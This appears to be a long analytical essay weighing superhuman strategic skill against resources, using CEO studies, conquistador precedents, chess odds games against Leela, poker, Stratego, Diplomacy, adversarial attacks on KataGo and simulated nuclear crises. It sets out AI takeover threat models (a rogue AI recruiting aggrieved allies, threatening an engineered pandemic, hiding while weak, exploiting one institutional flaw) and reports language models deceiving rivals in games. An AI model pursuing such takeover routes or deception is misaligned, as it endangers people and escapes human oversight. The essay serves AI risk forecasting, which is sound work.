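Companies provide many more cases than countries do, and researchers have tried for decades to estimate what share of the variation in company profits depends on the chief executive. They allow for the year, the industry and the company's usual performance, then credit executives with the remaining differences that coincide with their tenure. Many estimates are near 15%.

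The method can find an effect where none exists. If a hundred people each throw a die five times, their averages will differ, and a careless analyst could conclude that some are better at throwing dice. *How much do CEOs really matter?* (Fitza, 2017) defends a 2014 test for this error. Fitza kept the real list of companies and executives but replaced the companies' profits with random numbers. The executives still seemed to explain 13.3% of the variation on average, compared with 17.7% in the real data, so only 4 or 5% of the variation could clearly be distinguished from chance.

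Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, blamed the statistical model. Adding thousands of executives to a model of this type always makes it fit better, even if the executives have no effect. After a standard correction, the effect fell to zero in the random data and to 13% in the real data. With a different type of model, better suited to executives grouped within companies and companies within industries, it was 0.1% in the random data and about 22% in the real data. Fitza answered that under more realistic assumptions about luck, the effect is almost indistinguishable from chance with any method. Luck can last for years, as when a drug company's rival has to withdraw a product, and then it looks much like leadership. *Leadership or luck?* (2021) applied a new test to politics, business and sport. It found significant effects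 of political leaders, mainly outside democracies, but, in line with Fitza, little evidence that chief executives affect their firms' performance.

The importance of executives may also have changed over time. University of Georgia's *Do CEOs deserve all the attention they get?* gives Quigley's estimate that the effect of CEOs rose from 6–8% in the 1950s and 1960s to about 25% in recent years. If he is right, returns to skill depend on the period as well as the person.

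A small share of the variation can still be worth a lot of money. In Quigley and Graffin's data, if executives account for 22% of the variation, one who is a standard deviation above average raises the company's yearly return on assets by about 3.7 percentage points. If they account for 4%, the increase would be about 1.6 points, which is still a third of the sample's average return of about 4.6%. The dispute over luck is unresolved, so executives may matter hardly at all or a good deal.

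### Small forces that took empires

A few people have gained far more power than we would expect from any of these studies. AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, a post by Daniel Kokotajlo, describes three. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later he had overthrown an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized the emperor at a meeting and gave orders through him. By 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque had taken strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

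In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo uses the cases to answer a simplistic model of military takeover, in which a conqueror has to be stronger than everyone else combined. Better weapons helped the conquistadors, but Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. Kokotajlo attributes the rest of their success to strategic and diplomatic cunning, which the Spanish and Portuguese had learned from earlier conquests. An AI system with a similar advantage in strategy and diplomacy might take power without inventing any new physical technology.

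The most persistent objection came from a commenter, Matthew Barnett, who attributed the American conquests mainly to disease. Smallpox killed huge numbers of people who had no immunity. Among the Incas, it killed the emperor and his heir and set off a civil war just before Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo replied that Cortés had taken the Aztec emperor hostage and found allies before smallpox struck, and that disease played no part in Afonso's success. Even if disease cost an empire 90% of its strength, a force that seemed to have beaten an opponent 10,000 times its size would still have beaten one 1,000 times its size.

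That arithmetic holds only if a society that loses 90% of its people loses 90% of its power. Barnett thought it would lose far more, since its chain of command would collapse and nobody would tend the crops. Kokotajlo later read three histories of the conquests and stood by the original claims. Afonso's campaign avoids the problem of disease, but it is the weakest precedent because he had more support from home and better ships, and aimed only to hold ports.

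Local allies make the cases harder to interpret. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, about 1,000 Spaniards fought beside 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors, making up roughly 1% of their own side. Cortés's skill may have multiplied a tiny force a hundredfold, or many people may already have wanted to destroy the Aztec empire, and the Spanish arrived in time to join them and took power afterwards. Either way, Cortés needed neighbours of the Aztecs who had grievances against them. An AI system looking for allies would also find plenty of people with grievances, but it is unclear whether they would accept its leadership.

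Picking famous conquerors can make conquest look easy. AI Impacts responds to this objection by noting that its three conquerors came from one small region within a few decades, and that Kokotajlo predicted there would be a third case before finding Afonso. This makes pure luck less likely, but a search for successes still leaves out the failures. For example, Pánfilo de Narváez, the commander whom Cortés defeated on the Mexican coast, took about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four of them reached Mexico eight years later. A fair estimate of a small force's chances would need a list of every such expedition. The three cases do show that an attacker can sometimes win with far fewer resources than the defender.

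### Beyond the human range

None of these studies includes a strategist outside the human range. Every president, king and executive in them thought at about the same speed, needed sleep and could attend only one meeting at a time. Extending the growth estimate in a straight line implies that a ruler ten standard deviations above average would add 15 percentage points to annual growth. The data neither support that figure nor rule it out. Returns to skill might flatten once a ruler stopped making obvious mistakes, or rise sharply once one mind could do the work of a whole ministry.

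Intelligence gives people a modest advantage over one another. Grace's essay for AI Impacts cites estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 earns roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ. It also compares a genius in the Stone Age, who might struggle all day for a pot of water, with an ordinary American who can order drinks from across the ocean. The American's advantage comes from knowledge and cooperation built up over thousands of years. An AI system can learn much of that knowledge by reading, and many copies of it could cooperate, so the modest advantage intelligence gives one person over another may be a poor guide to what the system could do.

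The finding that able rulers matter less under a parliament may not apply to AI either. Parliaments restrain kings partly because their members can understand what a king is doing and can refuse to pay for it. Those checks would restrain an AI strategist only as long as people could understand its actions and still controlled something it needed.

### Copying the strategist and working with AI

People might also respond to a better strategist by copying it. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019) supposes that whatever strategy an AI system with the wrong goals could use to gain long-run influence, a similarly sized group of people could use an analogous one to gain about as much. The name comes from a game theory proof that the second player in certain games cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could adopt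 it. If people with trustworthy AI held 99% of the world's resources and a rogue system held 1%, successful copying would leave people with about 99% of the influence.

Christiano offers this as an assumption to use in arguments and as something researchers could work to make true. The researcher Wei Dai objected that people may be unable to copy a strategy that is too subtle for them to understand. Still, people can often check or learn what they could not have discovered. Barak and Edelman observe that undergraduates now learn quantum mechanics, which took humanity thousands of years to discover. But their essay also describes a queen sacrifice in chess that can be justified only by an enormous tree of possible replies. To copy a strategy like that, people would have to follow an AI adviser's recommendations blindly, and they would need to be sure the adviser was on their side.

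People can understand some strategies perfectly and still have no use for them. An engineered pandemic would kill people and leave computers unharmed, so a rogue AI system could threaten to release one at much less risk to itself than a human attacker would face. People could not gain by copying this strategy, so they would have to prevent the attack. People may also give their advantage away. In the discussion under the post, paulfchristiano worried about people handing resources to an untrustworthy AI system because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

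People can benefit from AI without waiting for a rival's strategy. Grace argues in the AI Impacts essay that an AI agent should be compared with a person who has the best available tools. An agent that made art in 2022 would have been much faster than an artist of 2015 but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of 2022, who had image generators. Agents would still have some advantages, since they can take the final goal into account at every step and lose no time passing work between a person and a program. The time saved matters most in fast exchanges. For a large decision that takes months, a person loses little by stopping to consult a tool, just as someone buying a house has time to get out a calculator. Employers may also prefer a person with tools because they cannot tell what an agent's real goals are.

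Chess shows how this advantage can disappear. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of people and programs consistently beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman note that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game, presumably because the human partner no longer adds anything. People may keep a role in strategy much longer, since they hold the legal authority and know what they want. But if their judgment stops improving decisions, they will have to choose between overruling better advice and approving whatever the AI recommends. Their protection would then depend on whether their own AI systems were loyal and about as capable as the rival's.

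## Chess with missing pieces

When chess players of very different strength want a close game, the stronger one can start without a piece, which is called giving odds. Odds games are an unusually well-measured contest between skill and resources, because ratings measure each player's skill and anyone can count the pieces.

### Ratings and the price of a piece

If two players have Elo ratings R₁ and R₂, the first player's expected score in a game between them is

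E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁) / 400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. After each game, a player's rating rises or falls in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores.

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, an amateur rated roughly 1100, estimated their chance against Stockfish 14, a program rated about 3549. The rating formula divides the 2,449-point gap by 400, giving about 6.12, and raises 10 to that power, giving about 1.3 million. titotal should therefore score about one point in every 1.3 million games. The formula is crude for gaps this large, and titotal suspects the real chance is even lower, about the same as the chance of stumbling on a bug in the program.

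Odds games let us measure a piece's value in rating points. If a player rated 2400 gives a knight to a player rated 1800 and they then score equally, the knight is worth 600 points. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has often given students a knight, reports this break-even point in a passage titotal quotes. An advantage in resources is worth more to people who know how to use it, so the knight's value depends on who is playing. Kaufman puts it at about 1,000 points when the weaker player is an international master, the title below grandmaster, but at only 300 or so when a 1400 player faces an 1100 player, and perhaps 50 among eight-year-olds. Children lose pieces by accident so often that one extra knight seldom decides the game.

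### An amateur against Stockfish

titotal then removed pieces from Stockfish's side, set the program to its highest level on the chess website Lichess, and played. Without its queen, Stockfish lost about 90% of the games. Without two bishops it lost about half, though titotal played only a handful. Without a rook it lost about 2%, since titotal needed some 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win. Without a knight it won every time.

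titotal's method was to avoid serious mistakes and to swap pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, in which a pawn is worth 1 point and a queen 9, a full side has 39 points and a side without its queen has 30, so titotal began with 30% more. Once each side has lost its bishops and knights, the count is 27 to 18, an advantage of 50%, and the program has fewer pieces left with which to set traps. An extra rook helped less because it sits in a corner until late in the game. By the time titotal could use it, Stockfish had usually won back most of the missing material.

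The experiment was a response to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. He had compared humanity facing a superhuman AI system to an amateur who cannot expect to beat a grandmaster. titotal replied that an amateur with an extra queen can beat a grandmaster, or even Stockfish. If people discovered a rogue AI system early, they might have a similar advantage in resources.

A player who scores 90% against a 3549-rated opponent is performing at about 3900, so the queen was worth about 2,800 points to an amateur rated 1100. That should have looked odd, because on Kaufman's figures a 1400 player can give an 1100 player a knight, and we would expect an opponent 2,400 points stronger to be able to play without a queen. When titotal was a child, titotal's father, a strong club player, won many of their games without his queen. titotal attributes this to a child not knowing enough chess to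 use the advantage. Later results point to a second explanation, that Stockfish is bad at playing with a handicap.

### A forecast about AlphaZero

One writer on AI forecasting had made a similar argument with a calculation. AlphaZero's rating is about 3500. Kaufman also estimated that a pawn is worth about 200 rating points. If a queen is worth about ten pawns, AlphaZero without its queen should play like someone rated 1500. By the Elo formula, it would then score about one point in 317 games against a grandmaster rated 2500.

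The same writer argued from AlphaZero's play that a superhuman player does what good players already do, such as controlling the centre and attacking weaknesses, but more consistently. AlphaZero rediscovered on its own openings that people had used for centuries. Researchers found that its network computes some quantities that human players also work out, such as the balance of material, along with many that nobody could interpret. Experts can follow most of its moves, and it lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish. By the same reasoning, a superhuman adviser on making paperclips would presumably recommend good equipment and cheap metal. Critics answered that Go programs have departed further from human play, and that real life is richer than either game.

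The calculation was roughly right about the programs of its day. In early 2024, the volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's published method, let people on Lichess play against it without its queen. The program used an ordinary network and a setting called Contempt, which makes it allow for a weaker opponent. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put its strength without the queen at around 1800 on the site's scale for games of moderate length. Lichess ratings run well above those of FIDE, the international chess federation, so this was close to the forecast.

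About a year later the forecast was far off, at least for fast games. Kaufman (2025), in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, reports a survey of games in which each player had three minutes plus two seconds a move. With the white pieces but no queen, Leela broke even against people rated 2767 on Lichess. That corresponds to a FIDE rating of around 2500, the level required for the grandmaster title, and is about 1,000 points above the forecast.

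### Training against human mistakes

Leela improved so much because its developers stopped preparing it for perfect opponents. An ordinary program chooses moves on the assumption that the other side will find the best replies, so when it starts a queen down, every line looks lost. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Kaufman, 2025) explains that searching deeper only confirms this, and that the program picks the move that would hold out longest against a player like Stockfish. Such a move may pose no problems for a human. Ordinary networks also had not been trained on these positions. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) reports that they seemed to "hallucinate" missing bishops back onto the board.

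Volunteers therefore trained new networks for particular handicaps. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* (Kaufman) describes the training. A Leela network plays between 100,000 and 500,000 games without some of its pieces against a network that imitates people. One of these imitators was Maia, which learned from millions of human games to predict the move a person would make (Maia Chess, 2025). The two sides never swap colours, so the new network learns handicap play for one colour and human play for the other. It can then look for moves whose refutations people tend to miss.

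A change to the search, described in *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025), added more strength. Ordinarily, the program samples the opponent's possible replies and spends more and more of its time on the ones that turn out well for the opponent. With search-contempt, after a fixed number of samples, the program keeps sampling the replies in the same proportions, even if some turn out badly for the opponent. It continues to look for the best moves for its own side.

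Suppose Leela sets a trap. In the first 40 samples, the opponent takes the bait 30 times and plays the only safe retreat 10 times. The ordinary search soon finds that taking the bait loses, so it samples the retreat almost every time and drops the trap. Search-contempt keeps the opponent's chance of taking the bait at three in four, so the trap still scores well, and the program can use the extra search to work out how best to exploit the mistake.

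Joshi tested both methods without a queen against a fixed opponent. The table gives the percentage of games won.

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the ordinary method, a larger search eventually made the program worse at beating a fallible opponent, but with search-contempt the program kept improving as the search grew. Joshi reports that the change added about 150 rating points against people online.

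*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains the principle with rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses each option at random a third of the time breaks even in the long run, even against someone who always plays rock. To exploit that habit you have to play paper more often, and then an alert opponent can beat you with scissors. Leela takes this kind of risk when it retreats a knight to a worse square to avoid a swap, or steers a game into strange pawn structures that few people have studied. An opponent of its own strength would probably punish some of these moves.

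AlphaZero's style was a poor guide to how the same kind of program would play when behind. Many of Leela's moves look like mistakes to an expert, and by ordinary standards some of them are. Its refusal to swap pieces is easier to understand, because it is the reverse of titotal's method of swapping when ahead. Kaufman argues that refusing swaps makes sense against any opponent, because a player who is behind is better off with 8 points of material against 9 than with 4 against 5.

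### Leela against the best players

Two matches from 2024 show how much the training helped. In March the grandmaster David Navara played an ordinary Leela network that started without a knight, and won six games, lost two and drew two. In December Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical, won one game, lost six and drew seven against the specialised network, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). Another grandmaster, Aleksandr Lenderman, had lost 14 of 18 games that autumn with fifteen minutes plus ten seconds a move. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) compares this with the best earlier result at that speed, when the program Komodo Dragon won three games and lost ten against grandmasters.

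Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world and perhaps the best fast player alive, played Leela at three handicaps in 2025. He drew the match in which Leela had no queen, but it was only five games of bullet chess, with about a minute per player. With three minutes plus two seconds a move, he lost 14–2 to Leela without a knight. He had meant to play three games but kept going in the hope of a second win, which he didn't get. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) records that his peers in the world's top 50 had done worse, scoring 4% in 80 games against the same version. Nakamura then played Leela without a rook at the same speed and lost 9.5–4.5. He had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference, according to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025).

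In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could outscore Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games in which it gave up its queen in return for a knight. In the first 300 games, with three minutes each, Leela scored over 86%. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games with the extra time, and only Jeffery Xiong won more than he lost. He finished 20–14 after losing on his first day. The next best result was 25–32. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) also reports that Leela performed at a FIDE rating of about 2600, and that players who beat it usually needed more than 70 moves.

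Kaufman helps build these programs and runs them on home computers, so he has an interest in their success. But the games are public, and strong players with reputations to protect lost most of them.

### More time to think

Nearly all of those results come from fast games, and people do much better when they have more time. Joel Benjamin, a former US champion aged 60, won only one of 77 games in which Leela started without a knight and he had ten minutes plus three seconds a move, according to Kaufman's announcement of the Benjamin match. In January 2025 he played Leela at the same handicap with an hour plus thirty seconds a move, and Kaufman reported him leading 4–3 with one game to go.

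Benjamin said beforehand that an hour would be as good for him as ninety minutes, because his task was mainly to avoid overlooking anything. When many moves win, a person doesn't need to find the best one. The extra time goes into checking for traps, which Leela relies on.

An event in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025 tested this with more players. Nineteen people had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, with prize money for wins and draws. Leela played at blitz speed, up to twelve games at once on one machine. Without a rook, it won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average rating of 2166. Under the Elo formula, that 71% score gives a performance rating of 2321, about the strength of a FIDE master, the title below international master. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* compares this with Leela's blitz games against members of the world's top 50, where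 its performance rating with the same handicap was 2909. The difference of about 600 points is slightly more than the 500 or so that usually separates blitz from slow chess.

Playing without two knights in Jerusalem, Leela had a performance rating of only 1743. That figure is based on just five games. One was drawn because a computer crashed, and three of the opponents were children of 12 or 13 who were probably stronger than their ratings. Kaufman guesses that Leela's true level is nearer 2000. Either figure is far below what Leela achieves with large handicaps in blitz.

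The table gives Leela's score at different speeds. The versions of the program differ somewhat from row to row.

| Missing piece | Opponents | Time for each person | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | World top 50 | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 96% of 80 games |
| Knight | Benjamin | 10 minutes + 3 seconds | 90% of 77 games |
| Knight | Benjamin | 60 minutes + 30 seconds | 3 points from the first 7 games |
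| Rook | World top 50 | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 75% of 59 games |
| Rook | Jerusalem players | 90 minutes + 30 seconds | 71% of 31 games |
| Queen | Benjamin | 10 minutes + 3 seconds | 6% |

The last row matters for the AlphaZero forecast because a grandmaster with ten minutes on the clock did decisively beat Leela, a superhuman program, when it played without a queen, even though its developers had trained it for that handicap. Leela still performed at a rating of about 2000 in those games, not 1500, and its developers have improved it since. In December 2025 Kaufman, at 78, generally lost to it in blitz when it had no queen but generally won at slower speeds.

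The chess programmer Whittington (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, thinks the blitz results prove nothing because it is far too easy to blunder at that speed. Kaufman replied that few titled players will play long games for a small prize and that cheating is harder to detect in them, but he accepted that the engine's performance will be several hundred rating points lower at long time limits. Whittington goes too far, since Leela won most of its slow games in Jerusalem despite starting without a rook. But the time limit is one of the most important numbers to report with a handicap result.

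### Who plays, and which handicaps are too large

The million or so games on Lichess are also a biased sample. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a forum post that charts results by handicap and rating, suggests two reasons why the figures overstate Leela's strength. People who start winning consistently stop or move on to a smaller handicap, while people who keep losing stay to find out why. People also tend to copy Leela's speed and so play worse than they would against a person. A reader added that players resign early because the games are unrated. The prize events avoid some of these problems, but the entrants are still volunteers, and many have practised against the program for months.

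Some handicaps still let an inexperienced player beat Leela. One reader of that post had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess, though he had read chess books as a child. He played Leela without its bishops and knights, and won after nine attempts and about 40 minutes. After a few swaps, Leela had so few possible moves that he could check each one for danger. He expected to lose if Leela had two more pieces, because he would have to make more swaps before he could check everything.

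This supports titotal's general claim that some disadvantages are too large for any amount of skill to overcome, but titotal was wrong about where the limit lies. At titotal's level, an extra queen was nearly always enough to beat Stockfish, but in fast games against Leela it is nearly worthless.

### What counts as a queen outside chess

Stockfish's record without a queen set a lower bound on how well a chess program could play with that handicap. It was easy to mistake this for an upper bound because Stockfish was the strongest player in the world, but its developers had optimised it for even games against excellent opponents. Starting from an existing network, a small group of volunteers then raised the bound enormously in about a year. Similarly, if an AI system fails at negotiation or fund-raising when nobody has trained it to do either, its failure doesn't show how well a trained system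 could do.

A visible weakness can mislead in the same way. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* shows a blocked position in which White has extra pieces that can never get through. Beginners can see it is a draw, but Stockfish rates it as winning for White. The developers have had little reason to fix this because such positions are rare and Stockfish still beats every human player.

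However, Leela's methods may not carry over to strategy. Leela had an accurate model of its opponents and hundreds of thousands of practice games with an immediate result. A system trying to outmanoeuvre a government would have no comparable model of it and might get only one attempt. Its opponents could also use AI. An amateur with an extra queen and Stockfish's advice would almost certainly beat Leela, and the organisers of the queen-for-knight challenge refused the prize to anyone suspected of getting help from a program.

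Above all, nobody knows what would count as a queen in the real world, and titotal admits that the experiment offers very little help with this. A queen's equivalent would have to be much more than a 30% advantage in numbers, since generals have often beaten larger armies. It might be the combined armed forces of the world against a system that still needs people to keep its servers running. One reader objected that a capable system would not reveal itself while it was that weak, so even discovering it early would be a contest of skill. Chess players don't face this problem, because both see the whole board and know when the game has begun.

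Even in chess, experts misjudged how much the pieces are worth. The traditional values are 3 for a knight, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, but after a million handicap games, Kaufman thinks 3, 4 and 8 are closer to their worth at the start of a game. Nobody has run a similar series of tests for the resources an AI system might lack, such as a bank account, legal rights or people's trust. An AI system without a bank account could perhaps hire someone who has one, which would make the account worth about a pawn. Electricity is more like the king, because no amount of strategic skill can make up for losing it.

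## Games with bluffing, bargaining and exploitable machines

Outside chess, strategists rarely have complete information. A company bidding for a contract does not know its rivals' bids, and a government in a crisis has to guess what the other side will tolerate. Both can also negotiate, and both have opponents who study them for weaknesses. AI systems have played games with each of these features, with more mixed results than in chess.

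### Why good players bluff at random

A chess player can look for the best move in a position and play it every time, but a poker player who did that would give away their cards. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that when information is hidden, the value of an action depends on how often the player takes it.

Suppose the pot holds $100 and you have the last chance to bet. Half the time your hand is certain to win and half the time it is certain to lose, and your opponent cannot tell which. You can bet $100, and your opponent can then match the bet or fold.

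- If you bet only with winning hands, your opponent learns to fold. You collect $100 half the time, an average of $50.
- If you bet with every hand, your opponent learns to match every bet. You gain $200 half the time and lose $100 half the time, which is again $50 on average.
- If you bet with every winning hand and a random half of the losing ones, you average $75. An opponent who always folds gives you $100 in three hands out of four. An opponent who always matches gives you $200 in half the hands and takes $100 in a quarter of them.

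The last policy is a mixed strategy, which means it chooses between actions at random with fixed probabilities. An opponent who knows these probabilities still can't exploit them.

Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus used mixed strategies to beat four specialist professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player poker in 2017. The game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, too many to examine, so Libratus first solved a simplified version in which, for example, a bet of $101 counts as a bet of $100. It then computed a more detailed strategy for the later part of each hand when play reached it. A third component used the professionals' bets to find and fill gaps in the original strategy.

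Pluribus, a later program by the same pair, played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time and won about $480 per hundred hands, according to Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker*. One of the beaten professionals said, in a Carnegie Mellon University statement quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, that people also try to play mixed strategies but most cannot randomise perfectly and consistently. The humans knew what good play looked like but could not carry it out, which is a kind of headroom that chess doesn't reveal. Pluribus faced several opponents but never had to build a coalition, because poker forbids players to cooperate.

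### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible hands, but Stratego has more than 10³³ possible arrangements, so the methods that worked in poker require too much computation. Google DeepMind announced in *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) that its program DeepNash had mastered the game, but top human players were still better.

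A university team has since overtaken them. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, which learned by playing 163 million games against itself. When information is hidden, programs that learn this way can cycle through the same strategies, as when one rock-paper-scissors player switches to paper, the other to scissors, and the first to rock. To damp these cycles, the team penalised Ataraxos for straying too far from random play, and reduced both the penalty and the size of each learning step as training went on. A second network learned to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos samples plausible arrangements of those pieces, plays the game forward from them, and shifts its choice towards the moves that turned out well.

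Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom one veteran calls the best Stratego player ever. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned extra money for each win or draw. Visitors to the 2025 world championship then won 2 of 40 games against it. Training cost a few thousand dollars, and the main training run used about one five-hundredth as much computing as the earlier effort.

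Counting draws as half a win, Ataraxos scored 85% against Niemeijer. That is a lead of about 300 points under the Elo formula, compared with about 770 for the best chess programs over the best human. Sokota and colleagues warn that Elo fits Stratego poorly because good players randomise, which narrows the margins between them. Still, even a far better player loses some games when information is hidden, so a plan that depends on several successes in a row remains risky.

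The same techniques produced record results in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and dou dizhu, in which two players team up against a third. So hidden information no longer prevents superhuman play, at least where developers can build a fast and accurate simulator, which nobody has done for a parliament or a corporate merger. *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* describes a strong program for Generals.io, an online war game, and reports making the game's simulator 10,000 times faster.

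### Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy is closer to politics. Seven players each control a European power, negotiate in private, and then reveal their orders at the same time. They can break their promises, and a player without allies seldom does well.

Meta's Cicero, published in 2022, combined a language model with a planning program and reached human level in games with negotiation. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) calls its negotiation impressive and its tendency to deceive troubling, and notes that earlier programs had already reached superhuman level in versions of these games without negotiation. The machines' advantage over people was therefore smaller when they had to negotiate.

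Language models have since played Diplomacy with less specialised help. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a fine-tuned model that played a version without negotiation against earlier programs, including Cicero, with every program's search switched off. It controlled one power while copies of an opponent controlled the other six, and it won 22% of its games. Seven equal players would each win at most a seventh, or 14%. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that lets any language model play the full game, including negotiation, without special training. The larger models did best, but the smaller ones also played adequately.

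These newer results compare programs with one another. They suggest that some bargaining skill comes with general ability, but none shows a program building coalitions better than the best human players. Games provide less evidence of superhuman performance in coalition building than in any other part of strategic ability.

### Weak programs that beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained attacking programs solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Until then, Go had seemed as settled as chess. An ordinary Go program learns by playing itself, but these attackers played a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from their own side's moves. They had access to the moves KataGo's network would play in any position, but not to its inner workings.

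The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing while KataGo was behind on points, which ended the game. This worked when KataGo played with little or no search, and a simple rule about passing stopped it. A second attacker, trained against the repaired program, lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

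The second attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo was set to play well above the level of the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer. Yet the attacker is a poor Go player. It loses to amateurs, who lose to KataGo, so no single scale of skill can rank all three.

People can copy the method. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically any opponent. Other players have used the method against several other leading programs. Unlike the chess odds games, where greater skill made up for missing pieces, these games show that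 knowing one flaw can overcome a huge deficit in both skill and stones.

KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training, and the original attacker stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested this defence and two others against newly trained attackers. The second defence alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds, and the third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer. The first two rows of the table come from Wang and colleagues.

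| Defence | Positions the defender searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| None | 10 million | 72% |
| Training on ring positions (May 2024 network) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, against the last round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, against a fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, against the same fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

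Each defence had some effect, and the fresh attacker in the table almost stopped winning once the defender searched more deeply. But no defence made the program as hard to trick as a human player, and most successful attacks were new versions of the ring. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that meets only opponents that reason as it does never has to learn about the mistakes it shares with them.

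A commenter on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* asked whether KataGo has one or two bugs that more training could remove, or an endless supply. Later results suggest the supply is large, since the team also found an unrelated flaw in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing, but they do not show that it is endless. Defending against any one known attack took little computing, and in the nine-round experiment finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them. Faster ways of finding attacks might therefore lead to a sound defence.

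A superhuman rating is an average over the opponents a program has met, so a program that loses to one opponent in a thousand looks invincible until the others learn how that opponent won. People facing a superhuman strategist might find a position it badly misjudges, especially if its developers let them practise on a frozen copy. They could not count on finding such a weakness in a system that kept its workings private and learned from its first defeat, as Libratus partly did.

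The same reasoning applies to attacks by AI. The attacker that beat KataGo was worse at Go than an amateur. Similarly, long before an AI system is a good strategist in general, it might defeat a bank or a ministry by finding one flaw in the institution's procedures.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, tested how general-purpose models behave as national leaders. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games. Each pair of models played six, and each model played itself once. On every turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, and the actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Random accidents sometimes made an action more extreme than the model had chosen.

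The models often deceived each other. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. At moderate levels, it exceeded its announcements 70% of the time, and its opponents failed to adapt. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because a model deliberately chose it and twice because an accident escalated an action that was already extreme. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

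GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight when the scenario had a deadline. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weak resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. The pattern could be partly luck, though if GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its twelve games, all six would have landed in the deadline games about 3% of the time. Payne acknowledges that the deadline scenarios also differed in other ways. Still, a model's restraint in one setting poorly predicted its behaviour in another, much as KataGo's ordinary games poorly predicted how it handled rings.

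The models were trained on many texts about the Cold War, and the fictional states resemble the United States and the Soviet Union, so the models may have been imitating writing about strategy. Payne replies that each model kept its own style whichever side it played, and that the three behaved very differently in identical situations. He argues that if they were copying Cold War history, they would have behaved alike and mostly avoided nuclear use. This is evidence against all three following a single script, but it does not rule out imitation, because models with different training could imitate different writers, and Cold War authors wrote at length about using nuclear weapons.

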